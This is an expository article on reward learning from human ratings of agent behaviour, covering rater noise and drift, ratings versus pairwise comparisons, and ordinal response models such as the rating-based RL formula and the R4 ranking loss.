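# Predicting Human Ratings of Agent Behaviour: Rater Noise, Scale Use and Drift

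## What a rating predictor predicts, and why people are asked to rate

A rating predictor is a statistical model that takes a clip of an agent's behaviour and returns a probability for each grade a person could give it. For example, a person might watch a two-second clip of a simulated runner, a flat two-legged figure whose task is to move right as fast as it can, and grade it from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), where 3 means "ok". Engineers want such models mostly for one component, a learned reward function, which they can use to train the runner when nobody has managed to write a good reward by hand. A reward formula is easy to write for running fast, but not for a graceful backflip.

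The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward. The simulation advances in small steps. At each step the agent is in some state s (the positions and speeds of its joints, say) and takes an action a (the forces it applies to them). A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A short clip cut from it is a trajectory segment, and σ stands for either. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing that rule. A *reward* r(s, a) is a number attached to one state and one action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

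R(σ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ)

Many papers multiply the later terms by a discount factor below 1, so that distant steps count for less. When a model has learned r from people's grades, R(σ) is the *predicted return*, which stands for the quality the rater perceives. The *rater* is the person watching, and a *rating* is a grade from a fixed ordered scale, given to one trajectory on its own. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used segments of 50 steps in its simulated experiments. Raters don't grade individual steps, so fitting the model means spreading one grade over 50 rewards.

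### What goes into a grade

The grade depends first on the quality the rater perceives, which need not match the simulator's built-in score. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people grade clips of simulated robots, who often gave different grades to clips with similar built-in scores. Some of that variation will be error, and some may be taste. For example, a rater who dislikes a wobbling torso sees a worse run than one who looks only at the distance covered.

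The rater then has to turn an impression into a number, and people use the numbers differently. A severe rater gives lower grades to the same behaviour. Some raters keep to the middle grades (centrality), while others favour the ends (extremity). Raters also differ in discrimination, which is how much their grades change with quality. The rater's state at that moment also affects the grade. The rater may be tired, or may have just watched a bad fall that makes an ordinary stumble look decent. The remaining variation is random error, or rating noise, which occurs even when the same rater grades the same clip again under the same standard.

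Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose a large panel would give the clip 3.9 on average. This rater usually gives half a grade less, has become harsher by another 0.3 after 25 minutes of work, and errs upward by 0.2 on this occasion. The total is 3.3, and the nearest grade is 3. A lenient rater could also give a 3 to a clip that the panel would give 2.6. Telling the two cases apart requires several raters to grade the same clip, and the same rater to grade it at different times. Adding the parts is only a rough approximation, because grades are ordered labels rather than measurements. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) point out in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that a person scoring out of ten may not perceive the distance from 3 to 5 as equal to that from 5 to 7.

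Other fields divide judgements in much the same way. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the ideas of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein to radiation oncology, distinguishes level noise (lasting differences in judges' severity) from pattern noise (differences in how judges handle particular cases). The squares of the two add up to the square of the total noise. The article counts occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue or time pressure, as part of pattern noise. For someone building a rating predictor, occasion noise is worth treating separately because, unlike a rater's tastes, it does not last.

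Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, express such a division in equations. A many-facet Rasch model places the quality of the thing rated, the rater's severity and the boundaries between grades on one scale. Their version adds a term for each rater's discrimination, which can change smoothly over the session, and another for the influence of whatever the rater judged just before. They apply the model to smell tests and clinical assessments, not to agents, but the equations do not depend on what the raters are judging.

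A grade can depend heavily on who gives it. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 team submissions from the same material, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 expert ratings of biomedical papers on a three-grade scale. Differences in how severely judges graded accounted for 26% of the variance, and differences between papers accounted for 18%. When they also let each judge weight the kinds of scientific contribution differently, those weightings accounted for about half of all the variance.

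We should not assume these proportions hold for clips of a runner. At least three in four of the papers had only one rating, and when Ward and colleagues kept only papers and judges with two or more ratings, the share due to judges' severity shrank. The experts had also chosen papers they thought worth recommending, which narrows the range of quality. Clips of an untrained runner vary much more, from lying on its back to sprinting, so the clip should account for a larger share. Late in training, when every clip shows a competent run, the proportions are probably closer to those for research papers.

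### Predicting the grade or recovering the quality

A model can predict the grade this rater will give or estimate the quality of the behaviour itself. To predict the grade, it should include the rater's severity and tiredness, which makes 3 the most likely grade for the clip above, but to estimate the quality it should subtract them, which gives about 3.9. Random error limits both because nobody can predict it for a single clip, only estimate its typical size. A sensible predictor therefore returns a probability for each grade instead of a single grade.

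Someone training an agent usually wants to know the quality of its behaviour. Differences in severity between raters don't interfere with this as long as every rater grades every clip, which is why they cancelled out of the comparison between teams in *Too Late to Prune*. But if a severe rater grades the early clips and a lenient one grades the late clips, the fitted reward function assigns higher reward to the later behaviour partly because the rater changed.

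The builder of a rating model also has to decide whose judgement of quality it should recover. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgement, caused by factors such as inattention, fatigue or ambiguous instructions. It also describes a subjective view, in which every label is a valid judgement and raters simply differ. For example, liberal and conservative raters may judge the tone of a political text differently, each by a consistent standard. If the subjective view is right, correcting a label may remove a real opinion rather than fix an error. When a robot serves one household, the model should predict that household's taste, and none of it needs to be averaged away. When forty strangers grade the runner, the builder has to decide whether to train for their average or for some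 of them. Comparing the raters with each other won't reveal an error that all forty share, such as a weakness for showy movement.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Training on human judgement is older than training on grades. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework in which the agent models a trainer's approval and takes the actions with the highest predicted approval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made pairwise comparison the usual method. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The agent was then trained with a reward function fitted to those choices.

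A comparison doesn't show whether either clip is good. If the runner falls in both, the rater can pick the better fall, or declare a tie where the interface allows one, but cannot report that both attempts failed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider, so that people could also show how strongly they preferred one trajectory. The answer is still relative, though, and a rater can strongly prefer one failure to another.

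A grade out of five can also carry more information than a choice between two clips, at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits rather than one. Ratings of separate clips can then be compared with each other. Ten clips make 45 pairs, and if the rater gives each of the five grades to two clips, the ten ratings put 40 pairs in order and leave 5 tied. These comparisons are valid only if the rater used each grade to mean the same thing throughout.

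Each rating depends on the rater's own standard, which nobody else can inspect. Yu and colleagues had 45 online workers score identical robot clips from 0 to 10, and the average worker's scores differed significantly in distribution from those of 84% of the others. Among another 45 who could only answer "good" or "bad", the figure was still 58%, so a coarser scale reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. Asking raters to compare two clips largely removes the effect of differences in severity, because a severe rater is severe to both clips, but taste and carelessness still affect the result.

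*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of this trade-off. Experts both rated and compared the same Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. However, comparisons alone gave a ranking with arbitrary units, so the researchers needed the ratings on which the experts agreed to fix where "good" lay on the 1–5 scale.

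A builder also cannot assume that the two methods measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored language model answers from 1 to 7, one at a time in one condition and two at a time in another. The two sets of scores ordered the answers inconsistently in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different attributes when they can see a rival answer. It is an open question whether this carries over to two-second clips of a runner, which have fewer attributes to attend to.

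### Speed and workload

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent absolute scores, especially for simulated robots. White and colleagues later ran a user study on three of the same simulated robots, and their result favours ratings, at least on effort. They recruited 20 people with no prior knowledge of the simulations: seven worked on Cheetah (the runner), seven on Swimmer, and six on Hopper, a one-legged figure that had to learn a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order with a ten-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the rating scale had only two classes.

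Participants averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, though, so the people comparing got through about 17 clips a minute, more than the people rating. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to people having to choose between very similar clips.

Two classes are also the easiest rating scale, so the study cannot show that people would rate as fast with five grades. But Yu and colleagues found little difference in speed between two classes and a finer scale. Their workers took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds to rate a session of 200 clips as "good" or "bad", and 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores from 0 to 10.

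The speed advantage does not hold for every kind of material. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to make a comparative judgement. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time among eight participants, who had about twice as much to read when they compared. The results probably vary because a comparison adds viewing time but saves deciding time when the two items clearly differ. Putting an absolute number on a painting takes thought, while calling a two-second run good or bad takes very little, and choosing between two nearly identical runs can take a while. A builder should time both methods on a few dozen of the actual clips before choosing one.

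Participants' questionnaire answers in the study by White and colleagues also mostly favoured ratings. They found comparisons more demanding and difficult, felt more insecure and discouraged while giving them, and thought they had accomplished the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge. Kharyal and colleagues later measured a workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 among their eight raters. This supports the view that rating is light work, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether rating is lighter work than comparing.

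All of this evidence comes from small groups, with six or seven people for each simulated robot. The evidence on how many grades to offer is even more limited, because one expert, an author of the paper, supplied all the ratings in the human test of scales with two to eight classes, with three runs for each. Someone who knows the method and has watched the runner for months does not represent a newly hired rater well, and the new rater may well find seven grades harder to tell apart.

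White and colleagues also noted that raters may not stay consistent while the agent is learning, because their attention is limited and they grow tired. They left measuring that inconsistency, and how much it matters, to future work. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, proposes that a rater judges how far a clip lies from an internal quality threshold. The group tested this idea only on synthetic ratings, which a program assigned using reward boundaries set by hand, so the experiment could not measure the effects of fatigue.

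People's standards change as they rate. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people rated the same hundred clips twice in a session of about half an hour, and 27 of the 45 who scored from 0 to 10 gave significantly different scores the second time. One session in White and colleagues' study was just as long, and there the agent was changing too. If the ratings rise between the fifth minute and the twenty-fifth, the agent may have improved or the rater may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

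## Turning a predicted return into rating probabilities

A learned reward function might predict a return of 31.7 for a clip of the runner that a person rates 3. A *response model* is a formula that turns the predicted return into a probability for each grade. A builder needs one to predict ratings, and usually also to learn the reward function, because training mostly consists of adjusting the rewards to make the grades people gave as probable as possible. The choice of formula therefore affects the learned rewards too. Most importantly, it determines how far apart the grades are in quality, which the rater was never asked to judge.

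We number the five grades from 0 ("very bad") to 4 ("very good"), as White and colleagues do, and write R for the predicted return R(σ).

### Treating the grade as a number

The simplest method is regression, which treats the grade as a measurement and trains the reward function to bring R as close to it as possible, usually by minimising squared error. A clip graded 3 should then have a return of 3. This assumes that neighbouring grades are equally far apart, but a rater might give a 1 to anything that twitches forwards and save the 4 for a full sprint.

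The assumption affects what the agent learns. Suppose one policy always produces runs graded 2, while another produces runs graded 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Regression gives both an average return of 2, so training favours neither. But if the improvement from 2 to 4 is twice the improvement from 0 to 2, the second policy is better on average. Counting the smaller improvement as one unit, it averages 1.5 units and the first policy averages 1.

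Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, describe two more problems. Grades often pile up at one end of the scale, but ordinary regression assumes normally distributed errors. The spread of the underlying quality can also differ between groups or over time, and regression on the grades cannot account for this. Treating grades as numbers can miss real differences, find false ones and even reverse the order of two groups, and averaging several grades does not fix this. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that no analysis that treats grades as numbers can reliably detect these errors. They recommend the ordered probit model or something similar.

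### Models made for ordered grades

Ordered probit is one version of the *cumulative model*. It assumes that the rater perceives a quality R + ε, where ε is random error, and reports the interval into which that quality falls. Four cut-points c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < c₄ separate the five grades, and the probability of grade i is

P(i) = F(cᵢ₊₁ − R) − F(cᵢ − R)

where c₀ is minus infinity, c₅ is plus infinity, and F gives the probability that the error falls below a given value. A normal distribution for the error makes this ordered probit, and a logistic distribution makes it ordered logit. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre, a grade has cut-points at −1 and 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. At R = 0 that grade has a probability of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. If R rises to 1, the probability falls to 0.48, and the grades above now have 0.50 between them.

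The data can now determine the distances between grades, measured relative to the size of the rater's error. If two cut-points are far apart, errors rarely move a clip across both.

This causes trouble when the model fits the training data too well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the cumulative model to train reward models for language models. Their raters compared two answers on a seven-level scale, so the difference between two rewards takes the place of R. They proved that if every training example already lies between the right cut-points, multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. No finite solution is then best, and the rewards and cut-points grow for as long as training continues. They address this by penalising large cut-points. A neural network can easily fit a few hundred ratings perfectly,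 so the same problem is likely when training one on clips of the runner.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the cut-points can be fitted after the reward model is trained. On 448 held-out comparisons, a model that learned both together predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for cut-points added afterwards were 16.1% and 48.7%. The finished reward models were trained with different loss functions, so timing may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests choosing the response model before training the reward model.

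*A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) describes two other basic types of model besides the cumulative model: sequential and adjacent-category. A *sequential model* suits a scale on which each grade requires passing the one before. The probability of grade i is the probability of passing every earlier grade and then stopping at i. Some rating instructions come close to this. Kharyal and colleagues told people rating a one-legged hopping robot that the outcomes, from worst to best, were falling immediately, standing briefly, hopping once and hopping several times in a row. The stages are harder to name when the question is "how good was this run?"

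The *adjacent-category model* compares each grade with the one just below it:

log [P(i) / P(i−1)] = a(R − bᵢ)

When R equals the threshold bᵢ, the grades on either side of it are equally likely. Each extra unit of R multiplies the odds of the higher grade by eᵃ, where a is the discrimination. For example, if a = 2, the thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a clip has R = 2.5, then grade 2 has a probability of 0.56, grades 1 and 3 have 0.21 each, and grades 0 and 4 have 0.01 each. When a = 1, this is the polytomous Rasch model, or partial credit model, which *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) describes as the most frequently used model of this type. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each rater's severity.

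Here too, the data determine the distances between grades. A threshold differs slightly from a cut-point, where the rater is equally likely to give a grade somewhere above it or somewhere below it. Thresholds also don't have to rise in order. If b₃ is lower than b₂, grade 2 is never the most likely grade, which reasonably describes a rater who avoids the middle of the scale.

Bürkner and Vuorre find it difficult to think of a natural process that would lead to this model, and suggest choosing it for mathematical convenience. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) supplies a candidate by showing that the model is equivalent to a choice between options. Each grade has some appeal for the given clip, random noise raises or lowers that appeal, and the rater picks the grade with the highest resulting appeal. This seems close to what happens when a rater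 hesitates between two buttons.

### The formula for rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues designed their own response model for clips of simulated robots. It has four parts.

First, it rescales the predicted returns of all the rated clips to run from 0 to 1:

R̃ = (R − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

Second, it divides this range into one interval for each of the n grades, with boundaries 0 = B₀ ≤ B₁ ≤ … ≤ Bₙ = 1. The probability of grade i is

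Q(i) = exp[−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)] / (the sum of the same expression over all grades)

The builder sets k by hand to represent how noisy the labels are, and a larger k makes the probabilities change more sharply. When R̃ lies inside the interval for grade i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. The exponent for every other grade is zero or negative, so the most likely grade is the one whose interval contains the return.

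Third, the loss is cross-entropy, the sum of −log Q(observed grade) over all the clips. A clip adds 0.27 to the loss if the model gave the observed grade a probability of 0.76, and 4.6 if it gave that grade a probability of 0.01.

Fourth, the boundaries come from counting how many clips the rater gave each grade. Suppose the rater gave six of ten clips a 0, two a 1, one a 2 and one a 3. When the clips are sorted from lowest to highest predicted return, B₁ lies halfway between the sixth and seventh, B₂ halfway between the eighth and ninth, and B₃ halfway between the ninth and tenth. Each interval then holds as many clips as the rater gave the matching grade, though not necessarily the same clips. White and colleagues do this because people give the grades in very different proportions.

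### Expanding the formula

The product in the exponent makes the model look unlike the standard ones, but multiplying it out removes the difference:

−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁) = −kR̃² + k(Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)R̃ − kBᵢBᵢ₊₁

The term −kR̃² is the same for every grade, so it cancels when we divide by the sum. For two neighbouring grades this leaves

log [Q(i) / Q(i−1)] = k(Bᵢ₊₁ − Bᵢ₋₁)(R̃ − Bᵢ)

This is an adjacent-category model. The boundaries are its thresholds, and the discrimination at each step is k times the combined width of the two intervals that meet at that boundary. With five equal intervals and k = 30, the discrimination is 30 × 0.4 = 12 at every step.

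With unequal intervals, the discrimination differs from step to step. Adjacent-category models can allow this and still produce valid probabilities, whereas cumulative models with separate slopes can produce invalid ones, as *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) points out. If the slopes are completely free, the model becomes ordinary multinomial logistic regression, as *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) notes. White and colleagues' slopes are constrained by their formula, which assumes that a rater separates two grades more sharply where the intervals are wide than where they are narrow. They give no evidence that people do this, and a builder who doubts it can fit one common slope instead.

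With two grades, the formula reduces to plain logistic regression with slope k and threshold B₁. White and colleagues' user study used only two grades, so it didn't test the part of the model specific to longer scales.

The expansion also corrects an error in the paper. White and colleagues write that the probability of a grade is highest when the return lies exactly in the middle of its interval, and they repeat this beneath a graph of the case n = 5, k = 30 with equal intervals. The formula gives these values for that case:

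| R̃ | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The interval for grade 0 runs from 0 to 0.2. The probability of grade 0 is only 0.76 at the middle of that interval, compared with 0.92 at the bottom. The claim is true of the numerator, which rises from 1 at R̃ = 0 to 1.35 at R̃ = 0.1. But the denominator rises faster, from 1.09 to 1.77, because grade 1 becomes more likely.

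A derivative shows that this happens for any boundaries. Write mᵢ for the midpoint of interval i, and m̄ for the average of all the midpoints, weighted by their probabilities at the current return. Then

d log Q(i) / dR̃ = 2k(mᵢ − m̄)

Grade 0 has the lowest midpoint, so m₀ − m̄ is always negative and the grade's probability falls as R̃ increases from 0. By the same argument, the top grade's probability peaks at R̃ = 1. The probability of a grade in between peaks where m̄ equals that grade's midpoint. In the table, the peak is exactly in the middle of the interval for grade 2 and very close to the middle for grades 1 and 3.

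### What the rescaling does

The lowest and highest returns set the scale, so one clip with an extreme return can change the predictions for all the others. For example, five clips with raw returns of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 might be graded 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. After rescaling, the clip graded 2 sits at 0.5, and with k = 30 the model gives that grade a probability of 0.76. If the network assigns a return of 200 to a sixth clip, also graded 4, the clip graded 2 moves to 0.1, the lower intervals shrink to a fifth of their previous size, and the discrimination between grades 1 and 2 drops from 15 to 3. The probability of grade 2 for that clip falls to 0.27, although its raw return and grade haven't changed. A builder can avoid this by leaving the returns unscaled and fitting a and the thresholds directly, with a penalty like the one Afsharrad and colleagues use.

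Rescaling causes a second problem when nearly all the clips have the same grade, as they do early in training. Suppose the rater gives every clip a 0 ("very bad"). Grades 1 to 4 are then empty, so their intervals have no width and all four boundaries are at 1. Rescaling also puts the clip with the highest return at exactly R̃ = 1, where all five exponents equal zero. The model therefore gives that clip a probability of 0.2 for each grade, which means an 80% chance of a grade above 0, even though the rater has never given one. Training cannot correct this, because whichever clip has the highest return is always rescaled to 1.

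Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They obtained ratings from Gemini, a model that interprets images and text, and computed both the rescaling and the boundaries separately for each small training batch. Many batches contained only one grade, which distorted the boundaries, and the reward function came to predict the most common grade for everything. They solved this by making sure every batch contained all the grades and by weighting the loss according to how frequent each grade was.

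They also replaced cross-entropy with the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the observed grade (counted as 1 for that grade and 0 for the rest). This equals 2 × (1 − the probability of the observed grade), so the loss on one absurd label can never exceed 2, whereas under cross-entropy it has no limit. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, this change improved the agent's success the most.

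Training with absolute error protects the reward function against outlying labels, but it makes the predictor overconfident, which is a problem for anyone who wants accurate rating probabilities. Suppose a rater would grade the same clip 3 on 60% of occasions and 2 on the other 40%. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, whereas average absolute error is lowest when it predicts a 3 with certainty.

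### Ranking the clips instead

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), does not use rating probabilities. It repeatedly draws one clip from each grade and ranks the drawn clips by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. With three grades, a correct reward function ranks the clips 0, 1 and 2, matching the rater's grades.

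Ordinary ranks don't work for this kind of training because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the slope of the loss is zero. R4 therefore uses the soft ranks from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020), which change continuously with the returns. The method divides the returns by a smoothing strength, then finds the nearest point in the permutahedron, a shape whose corners are all the possible orderings of the ranks.

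For example, let clips A, B and C have returns of 2.0, 2.4 and 5.0, with a smoothing strength of 1. C is far from the others and gets a rank of exactly 2. A and B are only 0.4 apart, so they get 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1. If the rater graded them 0, 1 and 2, the loss is (0.3² + 0.3² + 0²) / 3 = 0.06. If the rater gave A the 1 and B the 0, it is (0.7² + 0.7² + 0²) / 3 = 0.33, and training can reduce it by raising A or lowering B. (The soft ranks always add up to the same total as the ordinary ones, here 3. The illustration in Kharyal and colleagues' paper, with soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5, adds up to 4.7, so it cannot come from this method.)

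Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that place every clip above all the clips with lower grades. They call this set of solutions *complete* because it includes every reward function that respects the grades, and *minimal* because it includes no others. If the order is right, the ranks in every draw equal the grades, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero in every draw, the order must be right, because any two clips with different grades appear together in some draw.

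The theorem assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and sorts the clips by it without error, that the model can represent that function, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks. A second version allows each soft rank to differ from the ordinary rank by a limited amount, which is just under 0.39 with five grades.

That last assumption is in tension with the purpose of soft ranks. Soft ranks become exact once neighbouring returns differ by at least the smoothing strength, and then they stop responding to small changes in the returns. If the reward function puts two clips in the wrong order and far apart, the mistake raises the loss, but the loss has no slope that would correct it. Kharyal and colleagues demonstrate exact ranks on random numbers between 0 and 100 with a smoothing strength of 0.065, where nearly all the gaps are too wide to provide a slope for training. In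 practice R4 trains agents successfully, probably because a new network gives all clips similar returns, so the gaps start out small.

The assumption of error-free ratings is a bigger limitation. Kharyal and colleagues discuss noisy ratings in an appendix and conclude that R4 fits the average grade a clip would receive, so it still finds the right order as long as better clips get higher grades on average. But their analysis leaves out how R4 draws clips. In their study with human raters, some people used a grade for only one clip. Every draw needs one clip per grade, so that clip appears in every draw, while a clip from a grade with forty members appears in one draw out of forty. If the rater pressed the wrong button for the lone clip, the mistake enters every draw. A clip's rank also depends on which other clips were drawn with it, so the rank cannot settle at an average such as 2.4.

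### Does the older loss pull returns to the middle?

Kharyal and colleagues argue that White and colleagues' loss pulls every clip's return towards the midpoint of its interval, which removes real differences between clips with the same grade. They base this on the loss's derivative, which for a clip with observed grade c simplifies to 2k(m̄ − m_c), where m_c is the midpoint of that grade's interval. They conclude from the derivative that the loss is lowest when the return is at the midpoint or either boundary.

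This does not hold for the end grades, where the loss pulls the predicted return towards 0 for the lowest grade and towards 1 for the highest. At the midpoint of grade 0 in the table above, m̄ is 0.149 and m₀ is 0.1, so the derivative is 60 × 0.049, or about 2.9, and lowering the return further still reduces the loss. With only two grades, both are end grades, so no clip's return is pulled towards a midpoint.

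The complaint is partly right. Grades in the middle of the scale do pull returns towards a point at or near their midpoints, and collecting all the clips graded 0 at the bottom also erases differences between them. White and colleagues list as a limitation that their method is not designed to distinguish between clips with the same grade. But ordered logit and probit behave in the same way, pulling returns towards the centre of each inner interval and outwards at the two ends. Clips with the same grade usually don't all end up with the same return, because R is a sum of rewards for single steps and the clips share only some of those steps.

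Kharyal and colleagues also count the boundaries as extra settings that R4 does without, which is only half right. White and colleagues calculate the boundaries from the ratings and set only k by hand, and R4 has its own setting, the smoothing strength. R4 does have an advantage when the scale changes. It needs only the order of the grades, so a rater can add a grade or merge two halfway through. The people in Kharyal and colleagues' study chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 grades.

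However, R4 gives only an ordering, not the probability of a 3 or the distances between grades. For three grades, returns of 0, 1 and 2 satisfy it perfectly, and so do returns of 0, 1 and 100. Suppose one policy always earns the middle grade, while another earns the top grade one time in ten and the bottom grade otherwise. The policy that always earns the middle grade has an expected return of 1 under both sets of returns, but the other policy's expected return is 0.2 under the first set and 10 under the second, so the better policy depends on which set is used. No loss can recover the distances from error-free ratings. Threshold models learn them from raters' errors, by placing two grades close together if a rater often confuses them.

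Someone who has trained a reward function with R4 can fit thresholds to it afterwards to obtain rating probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues' results suggest that this may work less well than learning the reward function and thresholds together, although they did not test R4 and their data were comparisons of text.

### Combining classification with regression

Wu and colleagues keep the older formula and add regression to it. They argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades, so that mistaking a 3 for a 4 is penalised as much as mistaking it for a 1. This criticism is fair for a classifier with a separate output for each grade, but not for White and colleagues' model, where all the probabilities depend on a single return. In the table, a clip at R̃ = 0.3 is most likely to get grade 1. The loss is 1.7 if the rater gave it a 2 and 11.3 if the rater gave it a 4, and in the second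 case training pushes the return up about three times as strongly.

The regression part turns each grade y into a target for the raw return, log(1 + α × the sum of y over the steps of the clip), with α = 0.5. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable when most early clips have low grades, but it also spaces the grades very unevenly. For a 50-step clip, the target rises by about 3.3 between grades 0 and 1, but by less than 0.3 between grades 3 and 4. An agent trained on such targets would gain far more by avoiding the lowest grade than by going from good to very good. The targets also tie the raw returns to a fixed scale, which should make extreme values like the 200 above less common.

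The total loss combines the two parts with weights that the model learns:

L = L₁ / (2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L₂ / (2λ₂²) + log λ₂

where L₁ is the cross-entropy and L₂ the squared error. For given losses, the best value of λ₁² is L₁ itself, and likewise for L₂, so whichever part currently has the smaller loss gets the larger weight. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to imitate how people shift between sorting and measuring when they rate. The weights depend on the units of the targets, however, so they are weak evidence about what goes on in a rater's head. In tests on six simulated tasks the combination beat the older method consistently, though only with synthetic ratings.

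### Grading whole episodes

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that quality is a sum of rewards for single steps. Its model lets a rater's grade for a complete episode depend on the episode's whole history. In the paper's test, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid had to collect three coins and then reach a goal. Whether reaching the goal earns the top grade depends on what happened many steps earlier, which a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express.

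Each episode has a list of features φ, such as which coins the agent collected and how far from the goal it finished. Each grade i has its own list of weights wᵢ, and its probability is proportional to exp(wᵢ · φ), where wᵢ · φ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. This is multinomial logistic regression, so Wu and colleagues' complaint does apply here, because the formula ignores the order of the grades. With seven features and four grades, it also needs 28 weights, while an adjacent-category model would need seven weights and three thresholds.

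Elahi and colleagues use the order of the grades only when they define an episode's reward as its expected grade, 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) and so on. This treats the grades as equally spaced, as plain regression does, so the steady policy and the erratic one, which both average a grade of 2, are tied again.

The agent adds an optimism bonus to the estimated reward, which leads it to keep trying behaviour it has little data on. The bonus shrinks as the number of graded episodes, n, grows. Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent is given a model of how its actions change the state. The constant in the bound contains a factor of e^(8B), where B limits the size of the weights, and this factor is nearly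 nine million when B = 2. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical bonus with 10/√n.

The proof also has a gap. It requires a certain matrix to be invertible, but the matrix is never invertible when each grade has its own set of weights, because adding the same numbers to every set leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one grade's weights at zero is the usual remedy and should repair the argument.

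All the grades in these experiments were simulated. To test how well the method tolerates error, Elahi and colleagues replaced a share of the grades, for example 10%, with grades drawn uniformly at random. The agent learned more slowly as that share rose. Random replacement is a rather crude imitation of human error, because a tired person who misjudges a good run probably gives it a 3 instead of a 4, and only rarely a 0.

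## Measuring how noisy a rater is, and modelling the noise

The simplest way to measure a rater's noise is to show them the same clips twice, without telling them, and compare the grades. Yu and colleagues did this with their 90 online workers, half of whom answered "good" or "bad" while the other half scored from 0 to 10. The hundred three-second clips came from three successful and three failed attempts by a robot arm to press a green button, and each clip showed one movement. The workers saw the clips in the same order both times. Three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repeat.

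The table compares the workers' average self-agreement with that of someone who picks every answer at random, each equally often.

| Scale and tolerance | Workers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0–10, same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0–10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0–10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last rows and concluded that the finer scale is no less consistent if we tolerate small mismatches.

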